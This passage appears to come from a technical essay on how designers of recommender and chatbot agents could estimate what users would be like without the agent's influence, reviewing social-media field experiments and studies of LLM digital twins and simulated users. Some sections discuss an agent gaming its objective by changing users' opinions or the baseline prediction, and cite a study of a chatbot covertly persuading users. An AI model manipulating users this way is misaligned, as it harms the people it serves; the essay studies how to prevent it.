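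One example of the error involves a shop that can recommend either of two items. One item leads to a purchase 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The old agent recommended each equally often, so its overall purchase rate was 50 per cent. A new agent always recommends the better item, so its true purchase rate is 80 per cent. A simulator that first draws the label "purchase" or "no purchase" at the old rate still predicts 50 per cent for the new agent.

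Tennenholtz and colleagues used conversations between people and 13 shoe-shopping assistants to train customer simulators on nine of the assistants and test them on the other four. With an unusually terse assistant, real customers wrote 11.7 words per turn and were negative 11.9 per cent of the time, while the standard simulator wrote 25.4 words and was negative 26.8 per cent of the time. Across all four test assistants, the standard simulator's variance in the total number of words was 1.76 times the human figure in two-turn conversations and 7.19 times in those with six or more turns.

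Carroll and colleagues' human model may have a similar weakness. It learns to predict tastes under another policy by reproducing each recorded session from an estimate of the user's initial tastes. That estimate comes from the whole session, so it can partly reflect what the old recommender showed.

Tennenholtz and colleagues largely removed the error with two changes. Their simulator updates its description of the user at each turn from the conversation so far, and it also receives the assistant's instructions. With the terse assistant, it wrote 11.8 words per turn and responded negatively 12.2 per cent of the time. These figures only measure how people write, so the test cannot establish that the simulator recovers anyone's tastes. Designers of a path-specific objective could use both changes if they gave the human model the baseline policy's instructions. If they instead gave it a summary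 of how the agent in training behaves, the agent could influence the prediction again.

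## Field experiments that switch a recommender off or replace it

Outside a simulation, nobody can look up a user's true tastes. But a company can find out what its users would be like *on average* under a baseline by giving the baseline to a random sample of them. Apart from chance, these users and those who keep the service start out alike, so a later difference between the two groups' averages comes from the service. The comparison does not show what any particular user would have been like.

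A control group of this kind also allows a check on a human model. The designers predict the baseline taste of each of the $n$ users the agent served, average those predictions, and subtract the control group's average:

$$\text{average estimation error} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat Z_i \;-\; \bar Z_{\text{control}}.$$

A model can pass this check and still be wrong about everyone, if its overestimates for some people cancel its underestimates for others. The check is also imprecise. If 1,000 people in the control group split evenly on a yes-or-no question, their average has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so a bias of one or two points will often go unnoticed.

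The largest experiments of this kind are about politics. They measure opinions with surveys, and most report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

### Paying people to stay away

The best evidence for the no-action baseline comes from an experiment run in the weeks before the 2020 US election. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27 per cent of them $150 to leave the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to leave for one week, so the comparison measures the effect of about five weeks' absence. Some people logged back in and lost the payment, but daily use was about 83 per cent lower in the six-week group than in the one-week control group.

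*Affective polarisation*, the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one, fell by a statistically insignificant 0.03 SD on both platforms. The results rule out an average effect of more than 0.04 SD on polarisation over issues such as immigration and policing. Political participation fell more, by 0.17 SD for Facebook and 0.09 SD for Instagram, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions.

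So a human model that predicted no change in people's feelings about political parties would have been nearly right on average. But changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. For example, leaving Facebook had little effect on an overall index of political knowledge, but it made people 0.10 SD worse at recognising real news events and possibly better at rejecting false stories.

About 20 per cent of the control group reported voting differently from how they had said they would at the start of the study. The estimated net effect of leaving Facebook on votes was much smaller, equivalent to 1.3 per cent of Trump voters switching to Biden, and it narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance. A baseline that froze each person's voting intention in September to remove Facebook's influence would have been wrong about one person in five.

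People under the "no action" baseline also partly replaced the platform with other apps. Those who left Facebook spent more time on other social apps and news apps, and the increase equalled about 26 per cent of the time that the control group spent on Facebook's app. For Instagram the figure was 57 per cent. Measuring people under this baseline can also change their habits. After the payments stopped, the six-week groups spent 23 per cent less time on Facebook and 15 per cent less on Instagram than the control groups did.

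A model fitted to one such experiment may not predict the results of the next. Allcott and colleagues compare their 2020 results with a 2018 study in which leaving Facebook reduced issue polarisation by 0.10 SD, well outside the range consistent with their own data. They suggest that the results differ because people in 2020 were getting a lot of political news from other sources during the presidential election, or because the two studies asked about different issues.

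The participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and about 0.2 per cent of them ended up in the final sample. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users in general, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits that make someone willing to leave Facebook for $150. Participants also knew they were in a study. Both groups left for at least a week, which made their experiences more alike, but Allcott and colleagues accept that knowing about the study could still have affected people's behaviour.

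### Going back to a chronological feed

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Social media worked this way before platforms introduced ranking algorithms, so it is a real example of an earlier policy. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 campaign.

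According to Iyer's (2023) summary, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the change lasted three months and greatly altered what people saw. On Facebook, uncivil content fell by almost half, while content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. People spent less time on both platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube. Yet affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge and turnout did not change significantly.

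A related experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut 23,377 users' exposure to content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. It found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims.

Both experiments removed the ranking algorithm from people who had already used it for a long time. The same results would appear if the algorithm had changed people's views years earlier and the change had lasted. The results therefore do not establish that ranking algorithms have little influence on political views, or that designers can choose freely among these baselines.

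### Switching on and switching off

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, could separate these explanations better because some of its users had been avoiding the algorithm. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and 24 per cent the chronological feed. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for one group and off for the other:

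| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Index of conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
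| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

In the table, all the effects of switching on are statistically significant and none of the effects of switching off are. If switching off reversed switching on, the index would have fallen by about 0.12 SD. The published significance level for switching off implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a full reversal. Neither change affected partisanship or affective polarisation, so an experiment that measured only those would have found no effect.

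Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference partly to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following them. People who already followed such accounts kept following them after the algorithm was gone. The researchers also examined what each person's chronological feed would contain at the end of the study. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, seven weeks with the algorithm increased the number of posts by conservative accounts in that feed by 60 per cent.

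For a path-specific objective, this means that stopping today does not recover the person the user would have been without any exposure. Under a baseline that switches them to a chronological feed from now on, the user keeps the accounts that the algorithm led them to follow, and probably some of the opinions too. If the designers care about the never-exposed person, this baseline has a target error that could reach about 0.12 SD on X after seven weeks of exposure. The gardening example assumed that past influence doesn't fade. The X results make that more plausible over a couple of months, but the researchers did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people, so they could not measure how quickly a known change wears off.

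The agent can also influence the prediction through the list of accounts a user follows. If the designers simulate the chronological baseline from the user's current list, the agent changes the baseline whenever it persuades the user to follow a new account. Using the list from before the agent's first action prevents this, but leaves out accounts the user would have found without the agent.

The unequal effects may also reflect differences between the people who had used each feed. Choosing the chronological feed took some effort, and the people who had done so were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one. Perhaps the algorithm never had much influence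 on the people who used it by default. The effects seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

A company could settle the matter for future users by keeping a random group of new users off the algorithm from their first day, but it is too late to do this for existing users.

### Feeds designed to be less divisive

Designers could also choose a baseline policy because they approve of its effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five candidates with a browser extension that changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and moved down insults and outrage. Another added news from credible sources. The experiment covered 9,386 people and ran for six months around the 2024 US election, with the platforms'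 own rankings as the control.

On average, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues put the long-term rise in that gap at 0.6 points a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of the rise. An earlier experiment on X, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), found that making hostile political posts less prominent produced a change of 2.1 points in only ten days.

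These effects are probably smaller than those of a full policy change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger reduction if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone.

### Other people's feeds

All these experiments changed the service for scattered individuals, while most of their friends kept the usual one. As Iyer notes, people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds the algorithm had ranked. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* adds that ranking can change what people write, because it rewards some kinds of post. Both groups in an experiment see those posts, so the difference between them does not include this effect.

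Whether the omission matters depends on the baseline. If the designers want to know what one user would be like if the agent left that user alone, everyone else's feed should stay as it is, and these experiments make the right comparison. But if they want to know what the user would be like had the company never deployed the recommender, everyone's feed should change, which no experiment on scattered users can achieve.

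A service's total effect could be much larger than the effect measured in an experiment. The Meta experiments on feed ranking found effects on affective polarisation below 0.03 SD, compared with a rise of 1.1 SD across the United States over 40 years. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, makes rough allowances for longer exposure, bigger changes to the feed and the influence of friends, and concludes that the total effect is probably 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. An effect of 0.03 SD in an experiment would then correspond to a total effect of between 0.3 and 0.6 SD, relative to a world without the service.

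Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of the rise in polarisation. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access, and other countries have not seen a similar increase. Any estimate of the size of the target error for a never-deployed baseline therefore depends on a disputed historical judgement, which larger experiments of the same kind would not resolve.

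### Influence smaller than the model's error

Experimenters have more control over the comparison with chatbots, because one person's conversation doesn't appear in anyone else's feed. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third used an unmodified chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation.

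Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

For the designers of a path-specific objective, the small shift is harder to deal with than the large one. Suppose that 50 per cent of users would support a policy after eight weeks with the unmodified chatbot, which is the baseline. Support is then 51 per cent after covert persuasion in its favour and 71 per cent after an open conversation. The designers have no control group, so they subtract a human model's prediction of the baseline from the support they observe:

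| Predicted support under the baseline | Apparent effect of covert persuasion | Apparent effect of the open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | +1 | +21 |
| 48% | +3 | +23 |
| 52% | −1 | +19 |
| 55% | −4 | +16 |

The designers can detect the open conversation in every row, but once the model's bias exceeds one point, they cannot tell even the direction of the covert influence. Using the same model to compare two chatbots would remove a constant bias, but not one that depended on what each chatbot had said.

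A control group avoids this bias, but it has to be very large to detect a small effect. A simple comparison needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point difference on an evenly split question, whereas fewer than 100 in each would be enough to detect 21 points. Asking people for their opinions beforehand reduces the number needed for one point to about 14,000 in each group, if the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8. A large company could manage that, but most researchers could not.

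Eight weeks is also short compared with how long people may use a chatbot. If the covert influence continued at the same rate and never faded, it would reach 6.5 points in a year. If people soon forgot the arguments, it might stay near one point. The average doesn't show how the influence varies between people. A net shift of one point could mean that one person in a hundred changed sides, or that six moved towards the chatbot's position and five moved away. An agent that could recognise the six would have more to gain by influencing them than the average suggests.

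When influence is this small, real users' opinions can be closer to the counterfactual human's than the human model's predictions are. After covert persuasion, average support among real users is one point from the baseline, closer than any of the mistaken predictions in the table. But scoring the agent on users' actual opinions instead of the model's predictions would restore its incentive to change those opinions, and an agent that searched for ways to do so might find one with an effect closer to that of the open conversation.

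## How accurately models predict individual people

Designers without a control group have to rely on the human model alone, and language models are now an obvious choice for one. A language model that receives a description of someone, or their answers to earlier questions, can answer new questions as that person would. Researchers call the result a *digital twin*. They have tested twins and similar models on three tasks:

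- reproducing a real person's answers, which the model has not seen;
- predicting the average effect of a treatment on a group;
- predicting how one person would respond under a condition they did not experience.

An individual counterfactual requires predicting how a particular person would have differed under other conditions, and a model can fail at this while making other predictions accurately. Suppose a new feed makes half of its users 10 points keener on football and the other half 10 points less keen. A model that predicts no change for anyone gets the average effect right and every individual effect wrong. Similarly, a model could reproduce everyone's present answers perfectly but fail to predict how another feed would have changed them.

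### Reproducing people's answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 US adults, who also filled in surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later the participants answered the same questions again. An early version of the study found that simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85 per cent as well as people matched their own. The latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and varies how much the model learns about each person:

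| Prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing these scores by people's own consistency makes them look better than they are. On that scale, predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75 per cent. The simulation that uses interviews and surveys scores 92 per cent, about two-thirds of the way from that baseline to a perfect score.

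People's own consistency also shows how accurate a frozen-state baseline would be, since that baseline assumes their answers don't change. Designers who know a user's answer today can predict the same answer in two weeks and be right about 80 per cent of the time, more often than any of these simulations. The comparison favours the baseline, because the simulations weren't given that answer. But a human model improves on the baseline only if it can predict who will change their mind, and this test doesn't measure that.

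Richer information did not improve predictions of choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error was between 0.27 and 0.29, about the same as the error from predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). People who repeated the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

Olivier Toubia and colleagues built a public set of twins, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), from 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions. The twins' accuracy on questions they had not seen was 72 per cent, or 88 per cent of people's own consistency. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then gave the same people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Their accuracy measure is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range:

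| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, language model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to about 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers added almost no accuracy beyond what demographic details provided. They did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins' answers track variation between people, but a correlation of 0.20 explains only about 4 per cent of that variation. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes, no set of inputs fully captures a person, so a twin behaves as some similar person might.

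Park and colleagues' latest results are more encouraging. Their simulations given interviews and surveys agreed with the real person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation only 64 per cent of the time. Simulations given only demographic details agreed with the real person 61 per cent of the time and with the generic simulation 75 per cent of the time. The newer model, the interviews and the more familiar questions could each explain why the simulations given interviews and surveys did better than those of Peng and colleagues.

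Another approach is to train a model on many people's behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In the final version, published in 2025, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models did. But it predicts each choice from that person's earlier choices in the same experiment, so this tests how well it can continue a real session rather than how well it can predict the session the person would have had under another condition.

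Critics doubt that such predictions will carry over to unfamiliar situations. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism for the behaviour it models. This matters for counterfactuals because two mechanisms can fit the same behaviour but imply different things about what the person would have done otherwise. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and found that language models' ratings then matched people's less well. The size of the drop varied between models.

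### Predicting average effects

Language models have done better at predicting averages than individuals. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 answer as participants would in each condition, then compared its answers across conditions to predict the effects. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones.

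GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the result has held up. The version published in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and reports accuracy similar to pooled human forecasts. Correlations stayed high for studies that appeared after GPT-4's training cutoff but were lower for 606 effects from 15 very large studies.

The predictions also systematically overestimated the size of effects, an error that correlation doesn't measure. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the effects predicted by simulations based on interviews and surveys had a correlation of 0.92 with the real effects but were typically 4.9 times too large. When the simulations used only demographic details, the factor was 8.2.

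Asking a model to forecast the result directly, without simulating participants, may avoid some of this. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the registered plans of economics studies whose results came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 for a forecast that used the average effect in the other papers. The models' uncertainty estimates were also roughly accurate. For five of the six models, the published result fell inside the model's 80 per cent interval between 75 and 83 per cent of the time.

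Some of that error is chance variation in the published results, but a median error of 0.053 SD is still larger than the effects of about 0.03 SD on affective polarisation in the feed experiments. Designers could use a forecast this accurate to rule out a large average effect from a new feed, but often not to determine whether a small effect is positive or negative.

Predicting how effects differ between people is harder still. *The AI interviewer* describes an attempt to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Predicting one person's response means predicting an interaction between the treatment and that person's traits, so the 47 per cent figure is the more relevant one, although these figures also come from an old model.

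### One person under another condition

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) sets out when errors about individuals don't matter, using a model by Patryk Perkowski. Let $Y_i(z)$ be person $i$'s real response under condition $z$. The twin's response is

$$\hat Y_i(z) = Y_i(z) + \eta_i + \beta_z + \xi_i(z),$$

where $\eta_i$ is an error about this person that stays the same in every condition, $\beta_z$ is an error that the description of the condition causes for everyone, and $\xi_i(z)$ is noise. Subtracting the twin's response in one condition from its response in the other removes $\eta_i$. The average effect is then correct as long as $\beta_z$ is the same in both conditions.

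An error that is the same in every condition cancels out of the difference between two simulated answers, but it remains in a path-specific objective, which uses the predicted baseline taste itself. If a twin overstates someone's chance of clicking football posts by 0.2 in every condition, it predicts the effect of a new feed correctly. But the agent overrates football posts relative to cooking posts and may show the user the wrong posts.

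*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) comes close to testing twins on individuals. It uses two experiments, each with 600 people from the Twin-2K-500 panel, that compared opt-in and opt-out wording, one for organ donation and the other for green energy. GPT-5.4 predicted each participant's choice under both wordings from their full profile. The average differences between its predictions, −0.28 for organ donation and −0.20 for green energy, were substantially biased. Each participant answered under only one wording, so the experiments cannot show whether the predicted difference for a particular person was right.

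### When changing the prompt changes the person

Researchers usually simulate both sides of a comparison by writing two prompts that differ in one detail. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that this doesn't hold the person fixed. A real participant exists before the experiment, but a language model generates a simulated one from the prompt, so changing one detail in the prompt can also change the other details the model fills in.

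In one study, GPT-4o mini played a shopper looking at one of 40 grocery products, with the price set at levels from zero to twice the normal one. When the price was higher, the model also filled in a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for the competing product and a later expiry date. As the price increased, simulated demand rose and then fell, whereas real demand in a survey of about 1,000 people fell steadily. The model had apparently treated a high price as a sign of an expensive shop or a period of high prices.

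If $u$ stands for everything the prompt leaves out, the model tends to compute the left-hand side of

$$\sum_u P(Y \mid d, u)\,P(u \mid d) \;\neq\; \sum_u P(Y \mid d, u)\,P(u),$$

whereas an experiment that sets the price to $d$ measures the right-hand side. The left-hand side describes shoppers who happen to meet that price, and they may differ from shoppers in general.

A recommender's designers could make the same mistake by asking a language model what a user would prefer after a year with a chronological feed. People who choose that feed differ from other users, as the X experiment found, and a model that has learned this pattern may describe one of them instead of the user. The designers would then attribute a difference between two kinds of people to the influence of the algorithm.

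Adding details to the prompt improves predictions only up to a point. Demographic details improved the simulated demand curve but did not correct it. When Gui and Toubia also stated the competing product's price, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than its rival, because the prompt had drawn attention to a comparison that many real shoppers don't make. In another test, as they expanded the description of each person from 14 traits to 30, the error fell at first and then rose.

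Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model that the experimenter sets the price at random. This reduced the error for every model they tested, by between 1 per cent and more than 60 per cent. It also helped when they fine-tuned a model on the survey data. With ordinary prompts, the average error in purchase probability was 0.134, and it rose to 0.233 when they added irrelevant Amazon purchase records to the training data. The error was 0.113 when the prompts described the experiment, and adding the same records raised it only to 0.120. A company that trains its human model on both experiments and ordinary logs could similarly label each piece of data with its source.

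*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) finds the same drift in simulated surveys and in conversations with agents, and proposes detecting it by asking the simulated user about something the treatment cannot affect. If the chronological feed changes a simulated user's answer about where they grew up, the two prompts describe different people. Specifying the relevant traits in advance reduced the drift considerably. But unchanged answers show only that the traits the researchers asked about stayed fixed, and even a prompt that avoids drift describes a type of person rather than one particular user.

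### Simulated users in conversation

Human models for chatbots also have to predict what people say next. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks that developers normally give to simulated customers, then scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 for similarity to these people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike, gave all their information at the start, and rarely complained about mistakes. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

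Other studies find similar differences in style. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users were polite in 39 per cent of their turns and real users in 20 per cent. The default simulator in *AutoSim* (2026) wrote 37.5 words per message when it played someone using a search tool, compared with 12.8 for real users. Asking for short messages or supplying real examples changed the word counts, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

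A simulator can have an unrealistic style and still react to changes as people do, or have a realistic style and react wrongly. The title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states the second half of this warning. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested reactions with real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Several models then wrote the user's next message, and Huang compared how often real and simulated users pushed back:

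| Who wrote the next message | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |

Opus wrote replies for only about 200 conversations, but real users' rates were similar in that sample. All three simulators pushed back too often, and Luna's rate did not depend on whether the assistant agreed with the user.

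Luna instead reacted to whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it pushed back 21 per cent of the time when a separate model judged the assistant correct and 49 per cent when it did not. Real users' rates were 19 and 24 per cent. After some endorsements, Luna corrected the belief of the user it was playing. If a baseline feed contains misleading posts, a human model with this tendency would overestimate how well the counterfactual human resists them.

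Showing Luna real users' reactions to similar messages did not make it more sensitive to disagreement. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown brought the difference close to that of real users, though it still disputed challenges it considered wrong. The exact figures are less certain than the contrast between simulators, because the assistants in these conversations did not challenge people at random and language models did the labelling.

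### Which way the errors push a baseline prediction

Simulated people vary less than real people. In Park and colleagues' survey, the spread of simulated answers was 70 per cent of the real spread when the models were given demographic details, and 87 per cent when they were given interviews and surveys. Smith (2026) found, in the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, that synthetic respondents made some opinions look almost universal.

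A model that underestimates how much users differ pulls its predictions for unusual users towards the average. Suppose users click gardening posts 40 per cent of the time on average, but one keen gardener would click them 70 per cent of the time under the baseline. A model that halves the variation predicts 55 per cent. If this user clicks 60 per cent of news posts, the agent wrongly shows news. An audit that subtracted the prediction from the user's actual behaviour would also find that the recommender had raised their interest in gardening by 15 points, even though it had no effect.

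Adding more variation isn't a remedy unless the model can tell which people differ from the average. Let $r$ be the correlation between predictions and people's real answers, and $k$ the spread of the predictions as a fraction of the real spread. If the average is right, the mean squared error is

$$1 + k^2 - 2rk,$$

in units where predicting the average for everyone gives an error of 1:

| Spread of predictions, $k$ | Error if $r = 0.2$ | Error if $r = 0.7$ |
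|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 1.21 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 1.60 | 0.60 |

The error is lowest when $k$ equals $r$. With the correlation of 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found, twins that vary as much as real people would predict individuals much worse than the plain average does. Designers who want accurate predictions for each user therefore need a different model from researchers who want a realistic crowd.

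Simulations also tend to exaggerate differences between groups, as Smith found. Suppose 60 per cent of one party's supporters and 40 per cent of the other's would like a certain kind of political post under the baseline, but the model predicts 75 and 25 per cent. The agent would overrate posts that fit each user's party and show them to moderates who don't want them. An audit would also underestimate any influence that had made users more partisan, because the predicted baseline was already too partisan.

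Better information reduces some of these group errors. In Park and colleagues' study, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups fell from 7.9 points with demographic details to 5.2 with interviews and surveys. People's own consistency varied by the same amount. But the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its simulation got the direction of group differences right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics, though a prediction can have the right direction and still overstate the difference.

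The bias from excessive agreeableness depends on the baseline. If the baseline policy shows people opinionated posts, an agreeable simulated user would adopt those opinions too readily, so the model would predict too much change. Under a frozen state, the model has no change to predict, but it may still overestimate how many posts the person would accept. That error favours bad posts. If real users accept a good post 60 per cent of the time and a bad one 20 per cent, a model that turns a third of refusals into acceptances predicts 73 and 47 per cent. The good post's advantage shrinks from 40 points to 27, so the bad post needs a smaller advantage elsewhere for the agent to choose it. A particular simulator may also err in the opposite direction, as Luna's frequent objections suggest.

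### The case for optimism

Models have improved quickly, and some of their remaining errors have known remedies. In Vivalt's study, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.030 for GPT-5.1 on the same questions. In Park and colleagues' survey, adding an interview and survey answers closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of simulations based on demographics and the consistency of people's own answers. A company may have years of a user's clicks, which could predict future clicks better than any interview.

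Training on experimental data seems particularly promising. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model predicted the distribution of answers in studies it had not been trained on about 13 per cent better than GPT-4o, a much larger model. In Gui and Toubia's grocery study, fine-tuning on people's choices at randomised prices cut the error from 0.532 to 0.134 on product categories outside the training data, even with ordinary prompts. A recommender company could train its human model the same way on users who receive the baseline.

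The agent also only needs to rank its options correctly, so a fairly crude twin is accurate enough for everyday choices between very different posts. It is less likely to be accurate enough for an agent that searches millions of posts for the highest score.

Some error will remain however good the models become. Participants in Park and colleagues' study changed a fifth of their answers within two weeks, and some of those changes may have had no cause that a model could have observed beforehand.

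### A direct test on randomised baseline data

Most of these studies test people under the conditions they were actually in, or compare group averages. A direct test would begin with the designers freezing the human model and recording its prediction for every user under the baseline, using only earlier data. They would then assign users at random to the baseline or the agent. For users in the baseline group, the counterfactual human becomes a real person whose behaviour the designers can compare with the prediction. Because the assignment is random, the typical error is the same in both groups:

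$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Z_i - Z_{i,\bar a})^2 \,\big|\, \text{baseline group}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Z_i - Z_{i,\bar a})^2 \,\big|\, \text{agent's group}\big].$$

Designers can measure the left-hand side, which gives them the individual error for people whose baseline behaviour they never see. It also reveals errors that cancel out across people, which a comparison of averages would miss. But the equation holds only if the prediction uses no information from after the assignment. If the human model updates its estimate using data from the agent's session, designers cannot test the updated estimate on the baseline group, which has no such sessions.

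The designers would need several benchmarks, including each user's last recorded taste, the group average and a prediction from demographics. Measuring some users twice within a few days would show how much of the error comes from users' own inconsistency, which no model could remove. The designers should also report results separately for different groups and recruit extra users from any rare group that an agent might target.

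The objective also requires predicting how people with baseline tastes would respond to the agent's posts. After some weeks, the designers could test these predictions by showing each baseline user one post that the agent would have chosen and recording whether they click. Ordinary logs don't show how users with baseline tastes respond to such posts. Only the first post shown to each user is a clean test, because seeing it may change the user's tastes. The test should include the posts that the model scores most highly, because those scores are the most likely to be wrong.

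To test predictions of influence, the designers could sort users by how much the model expects the agent to change them, then compare the agent's group with the baseline group at each level of predicted change. If the model is right, the actual difference between the groups should grow with the predicted one. Detecting a difference of 0.03 SD at one level with 80 per cent power takes about 17,000 people in each group, and the test can't confirm the prediction for a single user.

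Research on job training provides a partial precedent. Vivalt cites work by Raj Chetty and colleagues that uses digital twins to predict how trainees would have fared without their programme. Social Finance (2026), a non-profit working with the same research group, says researchers have validated the group's matching method against randomised trials. That method can draw on government earnings records. Nobody keeps such records of people's tastes, so a recommender's designers would have to collect them from users who agree to spend months with the baseline.
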